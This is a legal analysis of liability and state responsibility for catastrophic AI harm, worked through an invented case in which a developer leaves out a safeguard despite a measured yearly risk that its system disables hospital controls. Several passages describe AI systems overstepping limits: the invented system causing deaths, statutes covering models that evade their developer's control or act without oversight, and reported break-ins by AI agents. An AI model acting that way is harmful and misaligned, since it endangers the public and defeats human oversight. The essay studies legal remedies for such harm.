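Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Common-law courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, but they rarely extend it to new activities.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers of the most powerful AI models liable for a catastrophe that their model caused, "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The campaign group wrote it in 2026 as a model bill for American state legislatures. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted autonomously or contrary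 to its design. The bill's wording seems broad enough to cover victims abroad if the developer also offered the model in the state that passed the law.

The invented case would pass these thresholds easily, and the victims would not have to argue about the 1-in-200 figure. They would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the developer could run out of money. Strict liability also treats careful and reckless developers alike. That suits a law meant to compensate victims, but it means a finding of liability gives an outside government no basis for saying that the developer committed a serious wrong.

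Slabe supports strict liability in civil cases but thinks criminal liability should depend on fault. He proposes an offence modelled on the British crime of failing to prevent fraud. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe worries that convicting careful companies would discourage useful work. He argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction condemns the conduct and can support an order to withdraw the model. In the invented case, the developer would have to justify the delay in open court, with its own test result in evidence.

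### When an omission is an international crime

These are rules of domestic law, but people can also commit international crimes by failing to act. The UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Jean Kambanda, the prime minister during the 1994 genocide, partly because he failed in his duty to stop massacres.

A prosecutor would have more trouble proving the state of mind. Under Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, a crime normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Porro (2017), in *ICC Statute Article 30(2)(b)*, recounts that a chamber of the International Criminal Court read those words broadly in 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. It accepted that someone could intend a result if he knew of the risk and reconciled himself to it. If the risk was low,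 he had to have clearly or expressly accepted the outcome. Another chamber rejected that reading in 2009 and said that Article 30 does not cover recklessness. In 2014 the appeal judges in Lubanga's case set the standard at "virtual certainty".

A risk of 1 in 200 a year is far from virtual certainty. Even over fifty years, the chance of a disaster would be only about 22%. Under the 2007 reading, a prosecutor might have had a case against an executive who wrote in an email that the company could accept some patient deaths. Today that email would probably not be enough. Some scholars read Article 30 slightly more broadly. Badar reports that Kai Ambos thinks it may include certain forms of conscious risk-taking, but these require awareness or certainty of the consequence.

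A charge of crimes against humanity would also require an attack on civilians, the element that was hard to establish against Myanmar's generals. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000), a companion text to the Rome Statute, does not require the attack to be military. It does require many acts such as murder, which a state or organisation must have actively promoted or encouraged as a matter of policy. A company might count as an organisation, though the court's judges have disagreed about how closely an organisation must resemble a state.

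Under a footnote in the same text, a state or organisation may, in exceptional circumstances, carry out its policy through a deliberate failure to act, if that failure is "consciously aimed at encouraging such attack". Inaction alone is not enough to prove that the policy exists.

The footnote could apply if a militia were using the developer's system to cut off power to hospitals and the developer left the militia's account open because it wanted the attacks to continue. In the invented case, nobody is attacking anyone. The developer wants to save $40 million, and the regulator may be idle. A negligent developer does not expect the deaths, and even a reckless one has no policy of attacking civilians. R2P in its 2005 form would therefore not cover the invented case even if ten times as many people had died.

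### Marcus on reckless famine

Two writers have proposed extending international criminal law to cover recklessness about mass death. Marcus (2003), in *Famine Crimes in International Law*, wrote about governments that starve their people and blame the weather. His argument applies to AI developers only by analogy, although he thought it covered non-state actors as well as officials.

Marcus divides government conduct in a famine into four degrees. In the fourth, governments are too incompetent or corrupt to cope with a drought or a price shock. In the third, indifferent governments could arguably respond but ignore the famine. In the second, governments learn that their own policies are starving people and recklessly continue them. In the first, governments use hunger to exterminate people. Marcus would punish only the first and second degrees. Under his scheme, an official who could feed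 people but doesn't bother is not a criminal, however many die, unless the official's own policy is causing the famine.

Marcus argued that existing law already covered both crimes and that a treaty would only bring the existing rules together. For recklessness, he relied on superior responsibility, the rule that a commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if he ignores information about them and does nothing. Marcus imagines an official who sets a grain quota and sends men to collect it. One of them takes a family's last food, knowing that they will starve. The official reads reports of the starvation and keeps the quota. The collector has the knowledge that the crime requires, and the official's recklessness makes him responsible for the collector's crime.

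Marcus saw that requiring a policy was a problem, since it makes little sense to say that a government recklessly adopted a plan to annihilate its citizens. He replied that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had treated widespread acts as sufficient evidence of a policy. That reply is weaker at the International Criminal Court, whose rules require a policy to commit the attack. Marcus thought governments that have used hunger themselves might still sign such a treaty, because governments that practise torture had signed the convention against it. States might also cite the treaty as a reason not to send food to criminal regimes, but he argued that the threat of prosecution would encourage those regimes to admit relief workers.

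The idea of a reckless famine crime did not persuade many lawyers. In *To the Editors in Chief*, a letter to the journal that had published Marcus, Smyth (2003) welcomed the idea but argued that famine was only one part of a broader crime of genocide by attrition, which in Cambodia also involved disease and a collapse in births. The World Peace Foundation's *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025) described Marcus's article as the most ambitious attempt to define famine as an international crime, and noted that scholars of comparative politics had taken it up more than lawyers had. In 2019, as Dannenbaum describes, the members of the International Criminal Court agreed to make starving civilians as a method of warfare a crime in civil wars as well as in wars between states. That change does not cover a peacetime government that recklessly keeps a disastrous farm policy.

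The developer in the invented case would also fall outside Marcus's definition, because Marcus's reckless official has evidence that people are already starving, whereas the developer has only a forecast. The developer would resemble that official much more closely if the system disabled one hospital in March, the developer found out and left it running, and thousands died in June. Even then, a prosecutor using superior responsibility would have to find an employee who knew that people would die. The AI system could not fill the collector's role, because the law does not treat it as a person who can commit a crime.

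### McKinnon on endangering humanity

McKinnon would go further and punish the creation of a danger before anyone has suffered harm. She proposes a crime of "postericide", which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She models it on drunk driving. A court can convict a drunk driver who gets home safely, because driving drunk is a dangerous type of conduct. Postericide would likewise consist of creating or worsening a mechanism that could wipe out humanity if it continued to operate.

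In one of McKinnon's examples, a fossil-fuel multinational pays for research into spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and no regulator has the power to supervise the work properly. By 2100 governments are desperate enough to let the company go ahead. Global temperatures stabilise in the first decade, but within fifty years a financial crash destroys the company and the spraying stops abruptly. Greenhouse gases have been building up all that time, and total warming, about four degrees in 2100, climbs to seven or more. McKinnon uses the example to show how a gap in the law could let a private project endanger everyone, but she does not say who would be guilty.

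McKinnon bases the crime of postericide on what people would suffer as humanity approached extinction, when they would lose safety and food and could no longer count on either. This avoids the objection that extinction leaves nobody behind to be wronged. Another objection draws on the philosopher Larry May's view that international crimes are attacks on people as members of a group, such as an ethnic minority, since a danger to everyone does not single out a group. McKinnon calls the group requirement the weakest part of May's theory and prefers the view that widespread violations of basic rights are enough for an international crime. Her reply is fairly convincing as moral theory, but postericide is still far from existing law, and she acknowledges that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment.

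She also concedes that a new crime could further weaken an already fragile system of courts, and that rich and powerful people might hide dangerous work to avoid prosecution. Secrecy is a serious worry for AI because outsiders rely heavily on developers to report their own test results. An executive who could go to prison for ignoring a warning has a reason not to commission tests that might produce one. A law that also punished skipping tests would reduce that incentive, but investigators would then have to know which tests the developer should have run.

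Postericide would not apply to the invented case, because 3,000 deaths are far short of near extinction. McKinnon mentions AI among the technologies that might cause a catastrophe that large, but her proposal would cover only the most extreme failures, for which the evidence is weakest. Marcus's would cover much smaller disasters, but only after the deaths had begun. Neither would cover a developer that knowingly runs a small annual risk of killing thousands, before anyone has died.

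### Is allowing harm less bad than doing it?

Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who pushes a stranger into a river seems worse than someone who walks past a drowning stranger, even though a person dies either way. A developer might use this belief in its defence, arguing that it did not attack a hospital and that its only failure was to leave out a safeguard.

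The philosopher James Rachels challenged the belief that killing is in itself worse than letting die in a 1975 article, "Active and Passive Euthanasia". He imagined two men, Smith and Jones, who will each inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones comes in planning to do the same, but sees his cousin slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

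Rachels's example is powerful, but both men in it want the boy dead, and their malice may obscure a difference between killing and letting die that matters in other cases. Most people think a doctor may let one patient die to save five others but may not kill one for his organs. Since the developer has no malice, Rachels's example is not enough to judge its failure to act.

Philippa Foot, who defended the distinction between doing and allowing harm, separated starting a harmful sequence of events, or keeping it going, from failing to stop one already under way. On this account, the developer has a weak claim to have merely allowed the harm, because it built the system and keeps it running. Similarly, a haulier who sends out a lorry after a mechanic has warned that the brakes may fail has done more than omit a repair, because he has put the lorry on the road.

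An English case suggests that building a system innocently and discovering the danger only later is a weak excuse for failing to act. In R v Miller (1983), a man squatting in a house fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but once he knew about it he had a duty to do what he could, even if that meant only calling the fire brigade. A passer-by who saw smoke at the window would have had no such duty under English criminal law.

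The defence is stronger when a stranger misuses the system. If a criminal uses it to write a computer worm, the criminal's choice comes between the developer's omission and the damage. Courts often excuse a defendant when another person's misuse was unforeseeable, but many AI companies publicly acknowledge that people may misuse their systems. American states disagree about whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar disagreement over AI. In the invented case, no criminal misused the system, so the developer doesn't have this stronger defence.

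The home state can argue more plausibly than the developer that it merely allowed the harm, because it neither built nor ran the system. A complaint against it has to rest on a duty to control the developer.

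## When the developer's failure becomes its government's breach

To bring a complaint over the missing safeguard, the affected state must show either that the developer's conduct counts as the conduct of its home state or that the home state broke a duty to control the developer.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility are not a treaty. The General Assembly commended them to governments and left open whether to adopt them (Bodansky and Crook, *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*).

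A state is responsible for its organs, such as ministries, courts and regulators, and for what the International Law Commission calls its agents, who act under the direction, instigation or control of those organs. A company is normally neither, but there are two main exceptions. Under Article 8, a company's conduct is the state's if the company is in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 5, its conduct is the state's if the law gives the company some governmental authority and the company is using that authority at the time. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets or buys carriages.

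An AI developer would rarely fit either exception. A licence to operate does not give it public authority, and owning shares in it does not by itself make a government responsible for it. The omission would be the state's own if a ministry ordered the developer to leave out the safeguard to get the system sooner, but not if the ministry simply bought the system without asking questions.

The regulator, by contrast, is an organ of the state, and its inaction counts as the state's conduct however junior the official who failed to act. The conduct of a province or a member state of a federation counts in the same way. When Arizona was about to execute a German national, Walter LaGrand, in 1999, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, and said that Arizona's governor had to act in line with the country's international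 obligations. Arizona executed him anyway. A federal government therefore cannot excuse weak supervision of an AI developer by saying that its constitution leaves the subject to the provinces.

The affected state's complaint is therefore about the regulator, and it depends on a duty to prevent the harm, as in the Commission's example of the seized embassy.

### Is there a general duty to prevent harm abroad?

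The oldest authority involving a company is the Trail Smelter arbitration. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington state. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Later courts developed this into the no-harm rule, which requires states to prevent significant transboundary harm, meaning harm in one state from activities under another's jurisdiction.

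The standard is due diligence. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, but it does not guarantee that it will succeed.

Coco and Dias (2024) apply this standard to AI in *'Handle with Care'*. They rely on the no-harm rule and on what they call the Corfu Channel principle, which bars a state from knowingly allowing its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. In their view, a state that knows or should know of such acts must take all necessary steps against them, even if a private party is responsible. They add duties from human rights law and the law of war, and call the whole a "patchwork" of obligations.

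Some lawyers and governments deny that there is a general duty of due diligence. Neil McDonald argued in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* in 2019 that "due diligence" describes the care that particular rules require, so a claimant must first identify the rule. The dispute has been sharpest over cyberspace, where Finland, France and the Netherlands have said that due diligence applies. Israel's deputy attorney general said in 2020 that he had not seen the state practice needed to establish a customary rule. Britain took a similar view in 2021, noting that governments had described the relevant norm as non-binding.

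Coco and Dias reply that the label matters less than how far states must prevent, stop and redress particular harms. Their reply narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it, because a sceptic can accept that states have due diligence duties for smoke, marine pollution and genocide and still ask which rule covers software.

Neither of the two general rules fits the invented case well. The Corfu Channel principle is not confined to the environment, but it refers to territory being used for "acts", which fits deliberate hacking better than an unintended malfunction. The no-harm rule suits unintended by-products, but it developed around pollution. When the International Law Commission drafted separate articles on preventing transboundary harm, also in 2001, it limited them to activities that cause harm through their physical consequences. The patients' deaths and the burnt-out equipment are physical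 harm, but a home state would answer that they resulted from signals sent over a network, and that governments never agreed to treat software like a source of industrial pollution. The affected state probably has the stronger argument where people die, but no international court has decided the question.

### What Albania must have known

If such a duty applies, the affected state would have to show that the home state had jurisdiction over the source of the danger, knew or should have known of the danger, had the capacity to act, and failed to take reasonable measures, and that harm resulted. No court has set out these elements as a single test, and their weight varies from rule to rule.

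Jurisdiction is easy to establish if the developer's staff, offices and computers are all in the home state. If the developer rents computers in a third country, that country may also have a duty, since it can have the machines switched off. Once anyone can download and run the model, the home state may no longer have jurisdiction over the copy that does the damage, although it had jurisdiction over the developer at the time of release.

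The main issue in Corfu Channel was whether Albania knew about the mines in its waters. On 22 October 1946 the British destroyer Saumarez struck a mine there, and the Volage struck another while towing her. Britain put its losses at 44 dead and 42 injured. It suspected that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help, but in its *Judgment of 9 April 1949* the International Court of Justice found the evidence too weak for so serious a charge, and nobody established who laid them.

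The judges let Britain rely on inferences to prove that Albania knew about the mines, provided these left no room for reasonable doubt, because a state's exclusive control of its territory makes it hard for foreigners to obtain direct evidence. They would not presume that Albania knew merely because the mines were in its waters, and its control of the territory did not shift the burden of proof.

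Several facts suggested that Albania knew about the mines. It watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. Court-appointed experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past the coast on a moonless night, and observers at one of the lookout posts saw and heard it. When Britain swept the channel in November, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not about the mines, and it never opened an inquiry.

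The judges held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, according to the International Court of Justice's summary. *Corfu Channel Case*, a journal note, records that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented and objected to condemning a state on probabilities.

Albania's duty was only to notify shipping in general of the minefield and to warn the approaching squadron. Even if someone had laid the mines just the night before, too late for a general notice, the coastal authorities could still have signalled to the ships after a lookout reported them at about one o'clock.

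A regulator that has read the 1-in-200 test result knows of the danger, so its knowledge doesn't have to be inferred. If the result never left the developer's office, the affected state needs circumstantial evidence of the government's knowledge, like the lookout posts in the Corfu Channel case. It could point to the regulator's power to demand test results, to complaints from the developer's staff or to similar failures elsewhere, such as the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. This evidence would be weaker than Britain's, since a test result on a private server is much harder for a government to detect than a minelayer 500 metres away.

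A government might avoid investigating a developer to limit its own liability, but ignorance would give it little protection. Under Corfu Channel, a state that has to explain an unlawful act on its territory cannot simply reply that it does not know the circumstances. Later cases offer even less protection, because the duty to prevent genocide begins once a state should normally have learned of a serious risk of genocide.

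Marques argues that states using AI in their own cyber operations should be responsible for harm that was reasonably foreseeable when they deployed the system, including harm from well-documented weaknesses. He thinks only unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation. A regulator is one step further from the harm than a state running its own system, so his argument applies to regulators only by analogy.

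### What the state could have done

Capacity was central to Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the killings were genocide but that Serbia had not committed it. The Bosnian Serb army was not an organ of the Serbian state or completely dependent on it, and Bosnia had not shown that the killers acted on Serbia's instructions or under its effective control.

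Serbia had nevertheless breached its own duty to prevent genocide. It had strong political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb army, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and did not show that it had tried to stop the killing. The judges held that what a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people involved, which varies with its distance from them and the strength of its ties to them. A state cannot defend itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, since several states together might have succeeded.

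A home state usually has far more influence over a developer than Serbia had over a foreign army. It can fine the company, suspend its licence or order it to shut the system down. A ministry with no engineers may be unable to tell whether a safeguard works, but it can still order the developer to hire someone who can.

The fullest recent account of reasonable measures comes from the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, and this one applies to AI only by analogy because it concerned the environment. Foster reports in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that the judges confirmed a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care a state must take, and the judges called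 the standard for climate change "stringent".

Foster identifies seven elements in the judges' account. The first is a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and enough vigilance to make it work. The second is that states must "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess risks, and new knowledge may raise the standard. The others are relevant international rules, precaution, environmental impact assessment, notifying and consulting other states, and each state's capabilities. A poorer state may do less, but it must still use all the means it has.

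In the climate opinion, the judges also said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, even though the emissions are not acts of the state. The invented case has the same structure, with an AI system in place of a power station.

It is less clear what a diligent state would do about AI. Coco and Dias propose impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and human involvement. *From Compute to Coercion*, a conference abstract about AI-enabled operations that fall short of force, proposes regulating the companies that rent out computing power, which could identify their customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access in particular cases. The duty under international law would remain the state's, and regulating these companies would be one way to meet it. The abstract does not claim that the companies themselves owe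 duties under international law.

### When harm is necessary for a breach

The judges in the Bosnian case said that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs, although the duty to act begins earlier.

By contrast, a state can breach a procedural duty even if no harm is proven. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river border with Nicaragua without first assessing its environmental impact, even though Nicaragua had failed to prove that the road caused it significant harm.

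The judges awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide. Compensation required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between Serbia's breach and the deaths, and the judges could not conclude that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. They considered a declaration that Serbia had broken the law sufficient redress for this failure.

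This was a bleak result for the survivors. Serbia could not escape responsibility by arguing that its efforts might have failed, but it paid no compensation because of that same uncertainty.

### A rubbish tip and a mudslide

Human rights courts have more experience with governments that ignored warnings. Two European Court of Human Rights cases, one about a man-made danger and one about a natural danger, show how much the source of the danger matters.

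Öneryıldız v. Turkey concerned a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul with a slum beside it. In May 1991 experts reported that nothing had been done to prevent the methane in the tip from exploding. The methane exploded in April 1993, and the refuse buried about ten homes and killed 39 people, including nine of Mr Öneryıldız's relatives. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life, because the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk and could have installed a gas-extraction system in time without straining public resources. The court rejected the argument that the victims had chosen to live there illegally. It also criticised the criminal proceedings, in which a Turkish court gave two mayors suspended fines worth about ten euros each.

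Budayeva v. Russia concerned mudslides in Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus that often had them. One in 1999 badly damaged the dam meant to hold back the mud. A state research institute repeatedly asked for repairs and for observation posts that could warn residents, but the authorities provided neither. Mud struck the town several times in July 2000. Residents who had left their flats after the first slide went back the next day, and nobody stopped them before a stronger one hit. The official death toll was eight. In 2008 the judges found that Russia, too, had violated the right to life.

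In *Budayeva v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights said that courts must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on governments, which have to choose between priorities with limited money. It gave this concern more weight in emergency relief after a natural event beyond human control, such as a mudslide, than in dangerous man-made activities. A government can close a waste tip or refuse to license it, and by allowing it to operate, the government accepts some part in creating the risk.

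The judges found against Russia despite the extra latitude, because the danger was familiar and the authorities had been told what to do about it. They also considered how far a risk can be reduced, so a government has less latitude over a natural hazard when there is a known remedy.

By analogy, a home state should get little latitude over an AI developer. The system is man-made, a regulator can stop it, and the developer would pay for the safeguard, so the money would not come out of the budget for schools and clinics. A home state might reply that advanced AI systems are more like natural hazards because they behave in ways nobody predicts. That may be a fair point about a wholly new kind of failure, but it is weak when the developer's own test predicted the failure.

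In both cases, unlike the invented one, the victims lived under the government that had failed them.

### The precautionary argument for regulating AI

The dangers discussed so far were ones somebody had measured or could have noticed. Druzin and colleagues want states to act on a much less certain danger, human extinction caused by AI. They accept that scientists disagree about whether this threat exists.

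The first half of Druzin and colleagues' argument is the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration limits to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that it has become a general principle of international law, that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety have extended it beyond the environment, and that it can require action as well as excuse it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring seabed mining contractors must take precautions even when the evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

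The other half is the right to life. International human rights law binds states, not companies, but a state must protect people from threats that companies create. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must respond with due diligence to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, whether or not anyone dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to activities that are only potentially dangerous, such as running a reservoir near people's homes. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must keep assessing AI's risks and set up a licensing and supervision system that requires developers to take practical precautions, but they leave the details of that system to others.

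The uncertain status of the precautionary principle is a weak point in Druzin and colleagues' argument. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The seabed chamber saw only a trend towards making it customary, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, it still applied only to the environment. The 2025 climate opinion helps Druzin and colleagues by treating precaution as part of due diligence, but it too is about the environment. James Crawford, a leading authority on state responsibility, described the principle as one that can justify precautionary regulation. If that is all it does, it protects governments from trade complaints over AI restrictions but provides no basis for a complaint against a government that does nothing.

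The right to life could perhaps support the argument without the precautionary principle, but the case law for this is weaker than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They cite Daniel Billy v. Australia, a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about rising seas, to show that the Human Rights Committee will consider a threat ten to fifteen years away. The Committee did consider it, and upheld the complaint on grounds concerning the islanders' homes and culture. But it found no violation of the right to life, partly because that period left Australia time to protect them. A government could likewise argue that it has time to address a speculative danger from AI, though that argument works only if it uses the time.

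It is also unsettled whose lives a state must protect. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which accepted that a state can be responsible for significant harm to people abroad caused by activities on its territory. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when six young Portuguese people complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Portugal and 32 other countries. The judges refused to extend the other countries' human rights duties to people in Portugal, partly because they saw no foreseeable limit to the people a state might then owe such duties. The United States has long denied that the UN treaty protects people outside its territory, and China has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds every state, but this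 doesn't settle how far the customary duty extends.

The problem is smaller when a system could kill everyone, because it then endangers the home state's own citizens, who could bring a claim without any argument about borders. They would have no such claim in the invented case, where the system threatens only foreign hospitals.

The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted by Druzin and colleagues, has a different objection. He thinks there is "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, because AI's benefits are certain and substantial while there is no consensus that the danger exists. He would wait until regulators know more.

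Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, which means choosing the cheapest way to reach a goal rather than weighing the goal against its cost. They add that Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. These points answer the claim that precaution is always irrational well, but they are less helpful for deciding how much safety to buy, since even the cheapest way to remove a remote risk may cost more than anyone should pay.

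The strength of McGinnis's objection depends on what the state has to do. It is strongest against the suggestion by Druzin and colleagues that no AI product should reach the market until its possible harms, including any existential threat, are fully understood. Such a rule could keep useful medical systems off the market for years. In its 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice also declined to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. The objection is much weaker against a duty to test and report. McGinnis wants regulators to wait for better knowledge, but developers hold much of that knowledge, and regulators may never get it unless they require developers to share it.

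### The invented case

The developer had measured the risk at 1 in 200 a year, so the ordinary duty to prevent a known danger applies. The affected state does not need to invoke the precautionary principle.

Jurisdiction and capacity are straightforward, because the developer is in the home state, which already has a safety law it could use. The reasonable measure is also clear, because the climate opinion's formula requires legislation, procedures, enforcement and vigilance, and the home state has only legislation. The state might argue that a 1 in 200 risk is too remote to require urgent action, though the duty gets stricter as the possible harm gets more serious.

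Knowledge is the weakest part of the affected state's case, because the story leaves open whether the regulator ever saw the test. If it did, the case is strong, as long as a court accepts that one of the general duties covers AI. If it did not, the affected state must prove that a diligent regulator would have asked. It could argue that the law already gave the regulator a reason to ask, and that the government presumably saw a danger when it passed a safety law.

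Before the harm occurs, the affected state has a narrower claim. It could say that the home state had failed to assess the danger, warn it or consult it, and those failures might be breaches even while every hospital was still working. It could claim a failure to prevent 3,000 deaths only after those deaths had occurred.

### What a breach allows other states to do

Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state must end any continuing breach and make full reparation for the injury it has caused. In the years before the harm occurs, ending the breach would mean enforcing the safety law, so that the developer either installs the safeguard or switches the system off.

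A state can make reparation by restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or offering an acknowledgement or apology. The affected state would claim for the deaths and the $12 billion in damage, and would then have to prove causation, the point on which Bosnia's claim for compensation failed. The claim is good if the safeguard would almost certainly have worked, because enforcing the law would then have averted the disaster. Nobody could say that with confidence if the safeguard would have removed only half the risk. The International Court of Justice was more flexible in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million. For the district of Ituri, which Ugandan troops had occupied, the judges required Uganda to prove that particular injuries had not resulted from its failures. They based this requirement on Uganda's status as an occupying power, so a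 developer's home state would resist the comparison.

The affected state would also need a court with jurisdiction over the home state, and jurisdiction usually depends on the home state's consent. Albania and Britain agreed to put their questions to the International Court of Justice. The court awarded Britain £843,947 in December 1949, but the two governments did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

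None of this permits force. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and a regulator's neglect is not an armed attack. Countermeasures, which are normally unlawful but non-forcible acts meant to make the other state comply, are also subject to conditions. The judges in Corfu Channel unanimously held that Britain's minesweeping violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania had broken the law first. An affected state would be in much the same position if it sent its own engineers into the home state, uninvited and under naval escort, to install the missing safeguard.

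## How grave, how likely and how near the harm must be

A breach by the home state gives the affected state grounds for complaint, but whether outsiders may do more usually also depends on how bad the danger is. A trigger is the kind of event that can allow an outside response, such as a massacre or a failed safety test. The threshold is how grave, likely and near the harm must be before the trigger is met. Governments have not agreed on a threshold for an AI developer's negligence, so anyone who wants one has to adapt figures and rules written for other purposes.

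### Five parts of a threshold

The severity of harm, in deaths, injuries and damage, depends as much on what an AI system can reach as on what it can do. Assessing it requires information from both the developer, which knows which controls its system disabled in tests, and the affected state, which knows how long its hospitals can run on generators. In its commentary on the 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, the International Law Commission observed that the state at risk may know better than anyone which features of an activity would damage it most.

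Estimates of probability usually combine test results with guesswork. The developer in the invented case might have run thousands of simulations and found that its system disables hospital controls in 1 of every 50 network emergencies. If its engineers expect one such emergency every four years, the annual risk is 0.02 × 0.25, or 1 in 200. If emergencies happen every month, the annual risk is about 1 in 5. Outsiders with access to the system could rerun the simulations, but the frequency of emergencies is a matter of judgement, and the two frequencies here give annual risks that differ more than fortyfold.

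American states have begun to use outside evaluators, none of whom work for a foreign government. California makes the largest developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a news report, describes independent audits that Illinois will require from 2027. It also describes a centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, that will evaluate advanced systems for New York.

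Imminence is the time left before the harm. It fits an army massing on a border better than a constant annual risk. A risk of 1 in 200 a year is about 1 in 73,000 on any given day, so the hypothetical disaster would not look imminent until the day it happened. A better test is to compare the time left with the time the remedy takes. If the developer needs six months to build the safeguard, outsiders have to persuade it at least six months before the failure. Nobody knows when the failure will happen, and each month of delay adds about 1 in 2,400 to the chance of being too late.

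Reversibility is whether anyone could undo the harm. Engineers can restart a failed power station, but nobody can revive patients who died during the outage. Some of a developer's decisions are also irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because the developer cannot recall the copies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers whether a risk is difficult or impossible to reverse, how fast it would unfold and whether it would cascade. The affected state could assess part of the reversibility itself by holding drills to see how quickly its hospitals recover from a shutdown.

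The home state's failure to respond is the easiest part of the threshold to document, because the affected state can create a written record by sending a warning, asking for the test results, setting a deadline and keeping the reply. A regulator that responds with an inspection has met its obligation to respond, even if the inspection is slow. Without this requirement, outsiders could bypass a government that was already fixing the problem.

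### What counts as a catastrophe in American laws

American state laws give the most precise figures for catastrophic AI harm. California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with a very large amount of computing power.

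California's SB 53 covers only three kinds of incident, according to its text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An incident counts if a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

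The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures and kinds of incident, but does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. An Illinois law with a virtually identical definition takes effect on the same day, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The Future of Life Institute's model bill sets higher casualty figures but counts casualties over a longer period.

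| | Deaths and injuries | Property damage | Period counted | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident | In force |
| New York's law | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, excluding lost share value | One incident | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | At least 100 people killed, or at least 500 with substantial injury or illness | More than $1 billion | One event or twelve months for casualties; twelve months for property | Proposal |

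The model bill also counts a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, whatever the number of casualties.

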